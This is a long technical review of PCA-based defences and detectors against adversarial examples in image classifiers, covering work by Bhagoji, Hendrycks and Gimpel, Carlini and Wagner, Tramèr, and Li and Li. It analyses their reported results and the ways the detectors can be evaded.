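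Anti-whitening affects how a neural network learns even without an explicit penalty on its weights. If a first-layer unit has weight vᵢ on the shrunken coefficient, its weight on the original coefficient is λᵢ^(c/2)vᵢ. Gradient descent changes vᵢ in proportion to the shrunken input, so each step changes the weight on the original coefficient by λᵢᶜ times the usual amount. The random starting weight on the original coefficient is also multiplied by λᵢ^(c/2). After limited training, the network should therefore have learned to use the high-variance components but still respond only weakly to the others.

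By the same argument, whitening the images before training should make a classifier easier to attack. A direct test would be to train the same classifier on whitened, unchanged and anti-whitened images and attack each version. Bhagoji and colleagues report results for c = 1, 2 and 3, but none for negative values.

*Whitening and second order optimization both make information in the dataset unusable* (2020) reports that networks trained on whitened data were consistently less accurate on new images than networks trained on unwhitened data, regardless of how the whitening was computed. This fits the assumption that low-variance components carry worse information, but the result covers only clean images, not adversarial ones.

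*Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) describes several ways to turn a robust classifier into one that performs the same on natural images but is vulnerable to imperceptible changes. These include simple transformations of a trained model's weight matrices and a preprocessing step that decodes messages hidden in images. The paper also reports that fully connected layers are vulnerable when they respond strongly to low-variance components, but it does not test whether whitening leads ordinary training to produce such a response.

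### Attacks on the SVM

Bhagoji and colleagues count an attack as successful if the classifier labels the clean image correctly and the altered image wrongly. They divide the number of successes by the number of clean images that the classifier labels correctly, so mistakes on clean images do not make a defence look worse.

They test the SVM against a non-adaptive attacker, who targets the original SVM, and a white-box attacker, who knows B and the retrained weights. Since the map and the SVM together form another linear classifier, the white-box attacker can compute the smallest successful change exactly. This change lies entirely in the components that the projection keeps.

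In the two-component example, a non-adaptive attacker needs a change about 100 times as large as an adaptive attacker does, because the non-adaptive attacker doesn't know about the projection. This attacker moves the image along the old weights, (1, 100), so only about a hundredth of the change falls on the first component and remains after the projection. Flipping the label then takes a change of length about 100, which is 5,000 times the length needed without the defence. The adaptive attacker changes only the first component and needs a length of 1, which is 50 times the length needed without the defence.

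Keeping only 80 principal components protected an MNIST SVM against both non-adaptive and white-box attackers, but less against white-box attackers. To make the SVM misclassify 60% of images, non-adaptive attackers needed 25 times as much distortion as they did without the defence, and white-box attackers needed 6 times as much. At a distortion of 0.5, the defence cut the success rate of non-adaptive attacks from 99% to 2%, and that of white-box attacks from 99.04% to 19.75%.

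The white-box figure is a real improvement, since no attack on a linear classifier can succeed with a smaller L2 change. The defence also raised the distortion needed at other success rates, from 0.16 to 0.95 (with k = 80) for misclassifying half of the test images and from 0.5 to 2.5 (with k = 40) for misclassifying 98%.

Bhagoji and colleagues prefer to compare distortions rather than success rates, because success rates tend to rise steeply over a narrow range of distortions. The ratio between two success rates therefore depends heavily on the distortion at which one measures it. At a distortion of 0.5, the defence with k = 80 reduced the white-box success rate by a factor of five. At 1.3, where every attack on the undefended SVM succeeded, the defence with k = 40 reduced the rate only to 66.7%, a factor of 1.5.

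A common rule in PCA is to keep enough components to explain 99% of the variance, which on MNIST means k = 331. At that setting, 56.7% of non-adaptive attacks with a distortion of 1.0 still succeeded, compared with 5.9% at k = 100 and 3.4% at k = 80. The components ranked 101 to 331 therefore matter a great deal to these attacks, although they rank well above the 700th component, where Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector begins. However, a distortion of 1.0 is about six times what was needed to fool the undefended SVM on half of the images, so the projection could remove most of an attack's perturbation and the attack could still succeed.

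Keeping fewer components did not always lower the attack's success rate, which rose slightly to 4.4% at k = 30 before falling to 1.42% at k = 10. According to Bhagoji and colleagues, 60 to 80 components give the best compromise between accuracy and white-box robustness, because keeping more adds very little accuracy and keeping fewer adds essentially no robustness.

Some of the improvement might also be possible without PCA. The ordinary penalty ‖w‖² already discourages large weights, and a stronger penalty would discourage them further. Bhagoji and colleagues plot the trade-off for only one penalty strength. Comparing a projected SVM with an unprojected one that has a stronger penalty, at equal accuracy, would show how much of the gain depends on deleting low-variance components.

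### Attacks on neural networks

The gains were smaller for neural networks. Most of these experiments used a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 100 units and ten outputs, the 100-100-10 network. Besides FGSM and the C&W attack, Bhagoji and colleagues used a one-step attack that they call Fast Gradient (FG):

x′ = x + η · ∇ₓJ / ‖∇ₓJ‖

FG follows the gradient, while FGSM uses only its sign, and FG's L2 distortion is exactly η. In the white-box setting, the attacker computes the gradient through both the map B and the network, which is easy for any linear map using the chain rule.

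| White-box attack | Distortion | Success with no defence | Projection, k = 40 | Anti-whitening, c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FG | 1.0 | 41.42% | 16.7% | 17.06% |
| FG | 1.5 | 72.42% | 39.19% | 34.42% |
| C&W | 1.0 | about 65% | 29.5% | not reported |
| C&W | 1.5 | about 90% | 63.8% | not reported |

The C&W results are the most important because they come from the strongest attack. At a distortion of 1.0, projection more than halved the success rate. If we also count the images that each network gets wrong without any attack, the share of test images classified correctly rose from about 34% to about 68%. But the distortion needed for 90% success increased only from 1.5 to 2.16. At a distortion of 1.5, nearly two thirds of the attacks still succeeded.

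The per-pixel step FGSM needed to reach 90% success rose from 0.11 to 0.23. Bhagoji and colleagues kept the step below 0.25 because at 0.5 an attacker could turn any MNIST image into a uniform grey square.

They also made FG images for the 100-100-10 network and used them to attack a larger network with three hidden layers of 200 units. At a distortion of 1.5, projection with k = 40 reduced the attack's success rate from 51.2% to 13.2%, a factor of 3.9. The factor for FG in the white-box setting was 1.8, so here too the defence did better against an attacker with less knowledge.

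Projection raised the distortion needed to fool the SVM by a factor of about six, but only by about 1.5 for the network, partly because the undefended network was already much more robust. Half of the attacks on the undefended SVM succeeded at a distortion of 0.16. With 80 components, that distortion rose to 0.95, roughly the level of the undefended network, on which about 65% of C&W attacks succeeded at 1.0. Switching from the SVM to an ordinary network would therefore have improved robustness about as much as projection did, and would also have raised accuracy on clean images from 90.64% to 97.47%.

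Bhagoji and colleagues looked at altered digits to judge whether the extra distortion would expose an attack. In their examples, changes made against undefended classifiers became visible at a distortion of about 1.5 and obvious at about 2. By that standard, an attacker would have to make obvious changes to succeed 90% of the time against the defended network, but could succeed 29.5% of the time without obvious changes, at a distortion of 1.0.

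They also argue that the defence makes attacks easier to see. When they attacked a network with k = 70 and turned the altered coefficients back into an image of a 7, the change was visible at a distortion of only 0.5. This is plausible because the attacker can no longer hide changes in fine patterns. But a few digits judged by eye are weak evidence, and projection also blurs the digit, which makes the two sets of pictures harder to compare.

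### Anti-whitening compared with projection

Bhagoji and colleagues conclude that anti-whitening is slightly better than projection in both robustness and accuracy, but the robustness results are mixed. With c = 2, anti-whitening was marginally worse than projection with k = 40 at a distortion of 1.0, and about five percentage points better at 1.5. It raised the distortion needed for a 60% attack success rate by a factor of 1.7, compared with 1.5 for projection.

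These figures come only from FG, which takes a single step along the slope at the clean image. Anti-whitening with c = 2 deletes nothing, so a network could give a low-variance component a large enough weight to cancel the shrinking, and an attacker could then exploit that component. A C&W attack would better show whether this happens in practice, because it follows the network's response over many steps. Against projection at a distortion of 1.0, the C&W attack succeeded almost twice as often as FG.

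Anti-whitening's advantage in accuracy over projection depends on k. The network was 97.32% accurate under anti-whitening with c = 2, compared with 96.71% under projection with k = 40 and 97.38% with k = 60. As expected, accuracy fell as c increased and the shrinking grew stronger, from 97.45% at c = 1 to 96.83% at c = 3.

### The cost in accuracy

Keeping 40 components lowered the MNIST network's accuracy on clean images by 0.76 percentage points. Its error rate rose from 2.53% to 3.29%, so it made almost a third more mistakes.

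Accuracy differences of a tenth of a percentage point mean little here. With all 784 components, the map only rotates the image and loses no information, yet the network's accuracy fell from 97.47% to 97.32%. That 0.15-point drop is as large as the one from anti-whitening at c = 2. Bhagoji and colleagues suggest that projection can increase accuracy by preventing overfitting, because the network reached 97.52% at k = 70. That increase is five images in 10,000, well within the variation that retraining alone seems to cause.

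The SVM's reported accuracy is 91.52% without the defence and 90.64% with k = 80, a loss of 0.88 points. Elsewhere, the same paper gives the loss as 0.22% and as about 1.2%, neither of which matches these accuracies. Going down to 40 components lowered the SVM's accuracy by 2.49 points.

### Beyond MNIST digits

Bhagoji and colleagues applied the defence to smartphone measurements to test whether it works only on digits. Thirty people carried a phone while walking, climbing stairs, descending stairs, sitting, standing or lying down. Each sample contains 561 features computed from the phone's motion sensors, which an SVM uses to identify the activity. The training data came from 21 people and the test data from the other nine.

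Keeping 70 components reduced the success of white-box attacks at a distortion of 0.5 from 77.3% to 48.3%. The distortion needed for 90% success rose from 0.65 to 0.93, which is a factor of 1.4, although Bhagoji and colleagues call it a twofold increase. Accuracy fell from 96.67% to 94.37%, so the error rate rose by about two thirds. The defence still helps on these data, but it reduces accuracy more and improves robustness less than it does for the MNIST SVM.

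Bhagoji and colleagues found that projection only marginally improved the robustness of a network with four convolutional layers, which was 98.91% accurate on MNIST, though they give no figures for the improvement. This is the most serious limitation, since convolutional networks were the most accurate image classifiers of the time. Bhagoji and colleagues suggest that PCA probably removes local detail that convolutional layers use, but this would explain a loss of accuracy more easily than a failure to gain robustness.

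Another possible explanation is that convolutional networks have less of the weakness that projection repairs. A fully connected layer has a separate weight for every pixel, so it can respond strongly to a single component while ignoring others. A convolutional layer is much less able to do this because it applies the same small filters across the whole image. But *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* reports that state-of-the-art networks easily overfit low-variance components despite being convolutional. If so, deleting those components should have helped, but Carlini and Wagner found no gain when they repeated the experiment with their own attack.

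## Adaptive attacks that leave low-variance components unchanged

Hendrycks and Gimpel also tested whether an attacker who knows about the detector can avoid it. They repeated their iterative attack, with a step size of 1/255, and tried to keep the tail variance of each adversarial image close to the average for clean images. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the detector's score v over clean images. They added two terms to the attack's loss:

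−log(μ + σ − v) and −log(v − μ + σ)

These terms are logarithmic barriers. The first grows without limit as v rises towards μ + σ, and the second as v falls towards μ − σ. A search that starts between these bounds and takes small enough steps will stay between them.

The search produced no adversarial digits on MNIST and failed for 92% of the randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images. Hendrycks and Gimpel did not try it on Tiny-ImageNet because the public attack code they used there was hard to adapt. They concluded that it seems difficult to give adversarial images a typical tail variance.

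Even taken at face value, the CIFAR-10 result means that 8% of the images evaded the detector. The attack also had to keep v inside barriers one standard deviation from the mean. If v follows a normal distribution, a detector that flagged everything outside those barriers would raise false alarms on about 32% of clean images, which is too many for practical use. A usable threshold would have to be further out, which would make evasion easier.

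### Why a failed search proves little

An attack can fail because no adversarial images exist or because its search is poor. Carlini and Wagner describe a common cause of poor searches. The best weight c in their attack is about 1 divided by the size of the loss's gradient, so if the gradient varies by several orders of magnitude during the search, adversarial images become very hard to find even when many exist.

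Carlini and Wagner had to revise their own attack on a detector by Feinman and others, which runs a network many times with random units switched off and flags an image if the predictions disagree. Their first attack combined the classifier and the detector into one function, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. They traced the failure to the detector's score, which varies too much in scale because it depends on probabilities rather than logits. They then used logits and optimized each image to get the target label from several copies of the network at once, each with random units switched off. This attack succeeded 98% of the time against the same detector.

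The log barriers probably caused similar trouble, although Carlini and Wagner do not discuss them. The combined slope of the two barriers is zero at v = μ, about 1.3/σ halfway to the upper limit, and about 100/σ at 99% of the way. If a step overshoots the limit, the barrier becomes the logarithm of a negative number, which is undefined. On MNIST, overshooting is almost inevitable because the tail consists mostly of components with practically no variance, which come from the blank borders. A change of 1/255 along one of these components would move its whitened coefficient by more than 200 billion. The search could therefore fail on every digit even if adversarial digits with blank borders were common.

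Another experiment by Hendrycks and Gimpel suggests that searches with log barriers missed solutions. They used the same technique against a different detector, which measures how far a network's output probabilities are from uniform. The attack had to keep this measure within a set distance of the mean for clean images. It succeeded for 83% of images when the limit was one standard deviation, 63% when it was half a standard deviation and 70% when it was a quarter. But every image that satisfies the quarter limit also satisfies the half limit, so a perfect search could not do better under the stricter limit. Unless the difference between 63% and 70% is due to chance, the search missed solutions that existed for some images.

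The log-barrier test was adaptive, but an adaptive attack can still be weak. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) suggests running many attacks on each image and counting the best result, but Hendrycks and Gimpel report only one evasion method for this detector.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen published defences, almost all of which the defenders had already tested with adaptive attacks. They found that many of those attacks used a loss that was a poor guide to success, so even finding its minimum could fail to produce an adversarial image. The log barriers have a mild form of this fault, because they reject images that a practical detector would accept.

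*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) addresses the conflict between fooling a classifier and fooling a detector. Each step of the attack targets one or the other, rather than minimising a weighted sum of their losses. The attack also makes the two gradients orthogonal, so that progress on one loss interferes less with the other. It reduced the accuracy of four detection defences to 0% while their detectors flagged none of the images.

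### Attacking through the top components

In the whitened-tail detector, the variance v depends only on the tail coefficients, so a change of any size made up entirely of higher-variance components leaves v, and therefore the score, unchanged. An attacker can get these directions directly from PCA without searching for them.

The simplest way to produce such a change is to attack a classifier that uses only the top k components. Write this classifier as

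f(x) = g(Pₖx), where Pₖ = UₖUₖᵀ

Here Pₖ projects an image onto its top k components and g classifies the result. By the chain rule, the gradient of f is

∇f(x) = Pₖᵀ∇g(Pₖx) = Pₖ∇g(Pₖx)

since Pₖ is symmetric. The gradient is itself a projection, so it contains nothing from the components after k.

Now run gradient descent from the clean image x. Each step adds a multiple of this gradient and, to keep the distortion small, a multiple of x′ − x. The difference x′ − x starts at zero and only ever receives changes in the top k components, so it stays there. For every later component uⱼ,

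uⱼᵀ(x′ − x) = 0

and the corresponding whitened coefficient is unchanged. If k is below the start of the tail, the detector gives the adversarial image exactly the same score as the clean one. It flags the adversarial image only if it would have flagged the clean image too, so its true positive rate equals its false positive rate and its AUROC is 50%.

On MNIST, the attacker can use up to 699 of the 784 components, and on CIFAR-10 up to 2,499 of 3,072.

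There is a gap in this argument as an attack on the detector. The detector normally protects an ordinary classifier that uses every component, and an image that fools g(Pₖx) need not fool that one. Carlini and Wagner skip this step when they infer from their attacks on projected classifiers that Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector is broken as well. The gap is easy to close. The attacker can keep the ordinary classifier and restrict the change instead, by choosing δ to minimise

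‖Pₖδ‖² + c · ℓ(x + Pₖδ)

The gradient passes through Pₖ again, so the components after the first k are still unchanged. Carlini and Wagner report that the detector missed images they generated that differed from the originals only in the first k components, but they do not give the value of k or the distortion for this test.

FGSM cannot leave the low-variance components unchanged without modification. It takes the sign of the gradient at each pixel separately, and the sign of a vector in the top k components usually has nonzero coefficients on the others. The attack needs a method that follows the gradient itself, such as Fast Gradient or C&W.

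Anti-whitening, which shrinks low-variance components instead of deleting them, also directs attacks away from the tail. It multiplies the gradient along component i by λᵢ^(c/2), where c is now the strength of the anti-whitening, and the detector's whitening then divides by √λᵢ. At c = 2, the net factor is √λᵢ, which is small for every tail component. An attack on an anti-whitened classifier should therefore change the whitened tail much less than an attack on an ordinary one.

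### Keeping pixel values valid

The derivation above ignores the limits on pixel values. Suppose an image has just two pixels, a bright one at 0.5 and a black one at 0. Moving along the high-variance component changes both pixels by the same amount, and moving along the low-variance component changes them by equal amounts in opposite directions. An attack that moves the image by −0.1 along the high-variance component darkens each pixel by about 0.07. The black pixel can't get darker, so clipping returns it to 0. Only the change to the bright pixel remains, and it shifts the image by 0.05 along each component. If natural images had a standard deviation of 0.005 along the low-variance component, the shift along that component would be ten standard deviations.

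Clipping does not bring back the border artefact. A pixel that is 0 in every training image has zero covariance with every other pixel, so every component with nonzero variance has an entry of 0 at that pixel. An attack that uses only those components leaves the always-blank pixels unchanged, and clipping has no effect on them. Clipping causes problems in the rest of the black background, where some training images contain ink.

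In their original attack paper, Carlini and Wagner describe three ways to keep pixels valid: clipping the image after every step, putting the clipping inside the loss, and using the tanh formula. None of them automatically keeps the change within the top components. The tanh formula, for example, scales each pixel's gradient by a different factor. Carlini and Wagner do not explain how they dealt with this when they restricted their attack to the first k components, so their statement that the later components stay unchanged may be only approximately true.

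An attacker who must leave the low-variance components exactly unchanged can search only among changes that do so and also keep every pixel value within its limits. These changes form a convex set, which makes the search easier, but the smallest successful change may be larger. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) notes that limits on pixel values typically increase the smallest successful distortion. Including them raised the paper's guaranteed minimum distortions by 20% on average. The increase could be much larger for a digit on a mostly black background if the attacker may use only 25 components, because a combination of 25 broad patterns can hardly avoid pushing some black pixel below the minimum value. An attacker who may use 699 components has far more freedom to avoid this.

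Clipping matters much less against a projection defence, which discards whatever clipping adds to the later components. It also matters much less on CIFAR-10, where the C&W attack changes pixels by less than one grey level on average, so few pixels are close enough to black or white to need clipping. Against a detector, the attacker only needs a score below the threshold, so the later components can change somewhat.

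### Attacks on projected networks

Carlini and Wagner directly tested the projection defence, and with it the necessity claim. They trained 26 fully connected MNIST networks, each with two hidden layers of 100 units, on between 9 and 784 components. Accuracy was at least 97% for networks with more than 25 components and lower for those with fewer than 25. They then used full knowledge of the projection to make targeted adversarial images for each network.

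The network with 25 components was the hardest to fool, requiring on average nearly three times as much distortion as the network with all 784. Bhagoji and colleagues measured a smaller gain, a factor of 1.4 to 1.7, for the C&W attack with 40 components, but the two experiments differ in the number of components and in whether the attacks were targeted.

Carlini and Wagner nevertheless judged the defence insecure, because even the best of the 26 networks was easier to fool than almost any undefended standard convolutional network. The undefended convolutional network was also more accurate, at 99.5%. Changing the architecture would be a better way to get a robust digit classifier than removing components.

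The networks in that comparison differ in architecture as well as in their inputs, so Carlini and Wagner ran a second experiment that kept the architecture the same. They projected each image onto the top components, turned the result back into pixels and trained a convolutional network on these images. With at least 25 components, the network's accuracy was 99%, but it was no more robust than a convolutional network trained on the original images.

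The second result is more damaging because the attack needs no more distortion than before, even though the projected network ignores every low-variance component and the attacker gains nothing by changing them. For this architecture on MNIST, small adversarial changes do not require low-variance components. Bhagoji and colleagues' own test on a convolutional network found only a marginal improvement, which is consistent with this.

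Both results are for MNIST. Carlini and Wagner excluded CIFAR-10 because a fully connected network on PCA coefficients cannot use the spatial arrangement of pixels. Their second design avoids this problem, but they report no test of it on CIFAR-10 photographs.

### The cost of leaving components alone

The extra distortion an attacker needs depends on the direction of the classifier's gradient. For a fixed classifier, let M be the gap between the scores of the correct label and the highest-scoring wrong label. Suppose M changes linearly near the image, so that a change δ reduces it by hᵀδ, where h is the negative gradient of M. The smallest change that brings M to zero points along h and has length M/‖h‖.

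If δ must lie in the top k components, only the part of h in those components can help. The smallest change then points along Pₖh and has length M/‖Pₖh‖. The restriction therefore multiplies the distortion by

‖h‖/‖Pₖh‖ = 1/√s, where s = ‖Pₖh‖²/‖h‖²

The number s is the share of the squared gradient that lies in the top k components. If s is 1/9, an attacker limited to those components needs three times as much distortion. In the earlier example of a classifier with the score a + 100b, the share in the high-variance component is about 1/10,000, so an attacker who could not use the other component needed a distortion of 10 instead of 0.1.

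When the gradient is spread evenly over all components, s equals the fraction of components the attacker may use, which makes this case a useful reference point.

| Components the attacker may change | Share of the squared gradient, if even | Increase in distortion |
|---|---|---|
| First 25 of 784 (MNIST) | 3.2% | 5.6× |
| First 699 of 784 (MNIST) | 89.2% | 1.06× |
| First 2,499 of 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 81.3% | 1.11× |
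| First 9,999 of 12,288 (Tiny-ImageNet) | 81.4% | 1.11× |

The last three rows show how much more distortion an attacker needs to evade Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector completely. If the gradient is spread evenly, an attacker who leaves the tail unchanged needs only 6% to 11% more distortion. Even if half of the squared gradient were in the tail, the attacker would need 41% more. Evasion would require much more distortion only if the classifier responded overwhelmingly to the tail.

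*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves a related result for attacks restricted to a random subspace. For affine classifiers (a linear score plus a constant), the required distortion rises by a factor of about √(d/m), where d is the number of dimensions and m is the number the attacker may use. An attacker with a random 1% of the dimensions needs about ten times as much distortion, though according to the paper this may still be imperceptible in complex images. Principal components are not random directions, so the required distortion for a real classifier could be higher or lower than in the table.

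The formula describes one classifier under a restricted attack, so it doesn't apply to Carlini and Wagner's factor of nearly three, which compares two networks with different weights. Retraining on 25 components changes both the gradient and the gap between the scores. We therefore can't conclude from the factor that about a ninth of the squared gradient lies in the first 25 components.

In the earlier example of a classifier with weights of 1 and 100, deleting the second component raised the necessary distortion by a factor of about 50. If the classifier still uses both components but the attacker may change only the first, the factor is 100, because the attacker must also cancel the second component's contribution to the score. Retraining could also change the remaining weight and constant, which would change the factor again.

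One could measure how much more distortion an attack needs under the restriction by attacking a single undefended network repeatedly, allowing changes to a different number of top components each time. Carlini and Wagner do not report this experiment. The formula would still be only approximate, because a neural network's gradient changes as the image changes, and an iterative attack can exploit that.

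### Whether raising the cost is enough

Bhagoji and colleagues respond reasonably to the objection that attackers can still fool their classifiers. They say they aim to increase the distance between a clean image and the nearest adversarial one, not to make adversarial images hard to compute. By that standard, an attack that succeeds with more distortion does not refute the defence.

Carlini and Wagner's measurements confirm that projection made the fully connected network harder to attack, and by more than the defenders had claimed. It is still fair to call the network "not secure", because attackers can fool it with small changes.

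The answer does not help with convolutional networks, where Carlini and Wagner found that the defence did not make attacks any harder. Bhagoji and colleagues acknowledge that this limitation keeps their defence from reaching the best accuracy on image datasets, and propose trying nonlinear methods such as autoencoders in place of PCA. They also suggest that attacks could be easier to detect because their defence forces attackers to make larger changes. That may be true for some detectors, but not for Hendrycks and Gimpel's, because an attack through a projection changes the low-variance components only through clipping.

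Hendrycks and Gimpel defend their detectors in similar terms. They accept that future attacks may bypass each one completely, but expect evasion to force attackers to make more conspicuous changes, especially if a defender combines several detectors. Their evidence is that evading the detector based on output probabilities raised the average L2 distortion from 0.43 to between 1.08 and 2.82. Those higher figures are upper limits on the distortion an attacker needs, because they come from the same kind of barrier search that seems to have missed solutions. For the whitened tail, the formula suggests that evasion adds much less distortion.

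### From robust detection to robust classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that, if computing time does not matter, detecting adversarial images is easier than classifying them correctly by at most a factor of two in distance, even though a detector does not have to work out the right label.

Consider a classifier that can also reject an image. Call it robust at distance ε for an image x if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of x. Tramèr turns it into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2:

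1. Run the original classifier on the input x̂. If it does not reject x̂, return its label.
2. If it does, look for any image x″ within ε/2 of x̂ that it accepts, and return the label of x″. If there is none, return a random label.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to reach x̂. If the original classifier accepts x̂, the label is correct, since x̂ is within ε of x. If it rejects x̂, there is still an acceptable image within ε/2 of x̂, because x is one. The search may find a different image x″, but by the triangle inequality x″ is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so an accepted x″ must also have the correct label. Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect.

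Conversely, one can turn a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting any input within ε/2 of an image that the classifier labels differently. The detector accepts and correctly labels only the clean images on which the classifier is robust, so it may reject many others.

The search in step 2 is usually intractable, because the images a neural network accepts form a complicated set. It is tractable for Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector, which accepts every image whose tail variance is below a threshold. These images form a convex set, so a standard optimisation method can find the nearest one by shrinking the coefficients in the tail. Applied to this detector, Tramèr's construction therefore shrinks the low-variance components of a suspicious image and classifies the result, which is close to a projection defence without retraining. If the detector were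 robust at ε, this simple procedure would have to be robust at ε/2. That is very hard to believe, because Carlini and Wagner found no benefit from projection in a convolutional network.

Tramèr uses the theorem to check published claims. For each of 14 detection defences, Tramèr adds the reported false positive rate, false negative rate and error rate on clean images to get an upper limit on the share of images for which the defence fails. Hendrycks and Gimpel's reported results imply robustness on at least 76% of ImageNet images at an L∞ distance of 10/255. The theorem then implies that a classifier with 76% robust accuracy at 5/255 exists, but the best classifier available for comparison reached only 30%. Twelve of the 14 defences similarly implied classifiers much more robust than the best known ones on at least one dataset, and none of the papers mentioned this.

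This comparison goes beyond what Hendrycks and Gimpel claimed. The distance of 10/255 matches the step size of their FGSM test on Tiny-ImageNet, but detecting one fixed attack at that distance doesn't show that a defense can withstand every possible attack. Tramèr acknowledges that the comparison treats results against fixed attacks as estimates of the worst case. The gap between 76% and 30% is best understood as a measure of how poorly tests against fixed attacks estimate robustness.

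Tramèr argues that the implied classifier would be surprising even though it is impractically slow, because nobody knows how to turn extra computation into robustness. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, which suggests that robustness is limited by data rather than computing power, and the construction needs no additional data.

Defences with mathematical guarantees provide the best evidence that the factor of two is realistic, because weak attacks cannot inflate their figures. On CIFAR-10, one such classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at a distance of 4/255, and one such detector had 37% at 8/255. A claim of 90% robust accuracy for a new detector at 8/255 should therefore seem as surprising as a claim of 90% for a classifier at 4/255, where the best result at the time for classifiers trained without extra data was about 79%.

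## Detectors built on hidden layers and on single images

An attacker can evade the whitened-tail detector with a fixed projection because the detector's score depends directly on the pixels. *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics* (Li and Li, 2016) instead applies PCA to the outputs of a network's hidden layers, and *Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples* (Jere, Herbig and colleagues, 2020) applies it to the rows of a single image. With either method, the score is not a simple function of the pixels, so a fixed projection does not guarantee evasion.

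### A trace in the hidden layers

Li and Li started with the first fully connected layer of a VGG network, an ImageNet classifier. They ran PCA on this layer's outputs for 50,000 clean images and 4,000 adversarial images made with the original attack of Szegedy and others. They then divided each coefficient by its standard deviation over the clean images.

Some adversarial images lay 5 or 10 standard deviations from the mean on low-variance components such as the 3,547th, but the two highest-variance components did not separate adversarial images from clean ones. The coefficients of adversarial images varied more than those of clean images over the last 1,000 to 1,500 components, and less over the first 500 to 700.

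The smaller variation in the first components suggests that the attack weakens the signals the network normally uses. Clean images averaged about one class with a raw score above 20, while only about one in a hundred adversarial images had any. The network could still assign the wrong label over 90% confidence, because confidence depends on how far one score exceeds the others, and the other scores had fallen even further.

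A classifier that used only the tail coefficients separated adversarial images from normal ones with more than 99% accuracy, but Li and Li abandoned it. They reasoned that the tail has almost no effect on the network's decision, so an attacker who knew about the detector could remove the trace. Carlini and Wagner later exploited the same weakness in the pixel-based detector.

### Filter statistics and the cascade

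The detector that Li and Li chose instead uses the convolutional layers. Such a layer applies K filters at each of n positions in the image, so its output is a grid with K numbers at every position. The detector treats each position as a separate data point:

1. Run PCA on the K-dimensional points from clean training images, and record the standard deviation along each component.
2. For the image under test, compute the coefficients at every position and divide each by its standard deviation.
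3. Average the absolute values over the positions, which gives one number for each component: sⱼ = (1/n) Σ |zₚⱼ|, where p runs over the positions.
4. Add the minimum, the maximum and the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the features.
5. Give all these numbers to an SVM trained on clean and adversarial images.

Apart from the whitening, sⱼ has the same form as the score S(j) that Carlini and Wagner computed from pixels, but it averages over many positions in one image instead of over many images. This means sⱼ can be used to classify a single image.

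The detector is a cascade of SVMs, one for each convolutional layer. If the first SVM classifies an image as clean, the cascade accepts it. Otherwise the image goes to the second SVM, which uses the statistics of the first two layers, and so on. The cascade flags an image only if every SVM flags it.

This design reduces false alarms but also misses some adversarial images. Li and Li set each threshold so that a stage catches 97% of adversarial images on AlexNet, an older ImageNet classifier with five convolutional layers, and 98% on VGG-16. If each of AlexNet's five stages catches 97% of the adversarial images that reach it, the cascade catches 0.97⁵, or 86%. If each stage also flags half of the clean images that reach it, the cascade flags about 3% of all clean images.

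Detectors using a single layer were 57.5% to 79% accurate on AlexNet and 71% to 84% accurate on VGG-16. The cascade was 83.4% accurate on AlexNet and 90.7% accurate on VGG-16, and its AUROC on AlexNet was 90.7%. The test set contained 5,000 clean and 2,000 adversarial images, so if accuracy was measured over all 7,000, a detector that labeled every image clean would be 71% accurate.

The cascade also reached 97.3% accuracy on images from an evolutionary algorithm without training on any of them. Those images look nothing like photographs, which makes the result less impressive. A test with a ResNet-50 network and the DeepFool attack is more relevant, because DeepFool searches for the nearest class boundary and so makes small changes. In that test the cascade was trained on DeepFool images, and its AUROC stayed above 90%.

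Li and Li argued that gradient-based attacks could not target their detector because its statistics are not differentiable. This is weak protection, because an average of absolute values, a maximum and a percentile all have gradients almost everywhere, and a linear SVM's score is linear in its inputs. Only the final yes-or-no decisions lack a useful gradient, and an attacker can instead use the scores they are based on.

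### The re-test with the C&W attack

Carlini and Wagner found that the detector performed poorly even against an attack that was not adapted to evade it. They trained and tested it on C&W images. The first stage caught 62% of adversarial images on MNIST and 56% on CIFAR-10, with false positive rates of 37% and 40%. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, these figures correspond to AUROCs of about 67% and 61%.

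Carlini and Wagner report that the full cascade had false positive rates of 92% on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10. These figures are hard to interpret because their paper describes the cascade backwards, as accepting an image only if every stage accepts it. Under that rule, five stages that each independently flagged 37% of clean images would together flag about 90%. In Li and Li's cascade, later stages can only reduce the number of flagged images, so the rate could not exceed the first stage's 37% at the same threshold. It could still reach 92% if the thresholds were low enough for each stage to catch nearly all adversarial images. The first-stage results do not depend on how the stages combine, and they are poor enough to support the conclusion that the detector fails on these datasets.

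Carlini and Wagner do not show that the detector fails on ImageNet, where Li and Li tested it. They changed the dataset and the network as well as the attack. The first layer of VGG-16 has 224 × 224 positions, about 50 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image has pixels, and an average over so many positions is much less noisy. The detector could therefore do better on large photographs even against the same attack. Carlini and Wagner answer that ImageNet classifiers are easier to attack, which makes the detector less likely to succeed there, but they did not measure its performance on ImageNet.

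### Mahalanobis distance in feature space

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector that became a standard baseline. Let f(x) be the output of a hidden layer, μ_c the average output for training images of class c, and Σ the covariance of the outputs around their class averages. The detector measures the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

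D(x) = min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

The Σ⁻¹ term, which Euclidean distance lacks, gives more weight to deviations in directions where the features usually vary little. Lee and colleagues justify the formula by noting that if the features of each class follow a normal distribution with the same covariance, the class probabilities have the same form as a standard network's output.

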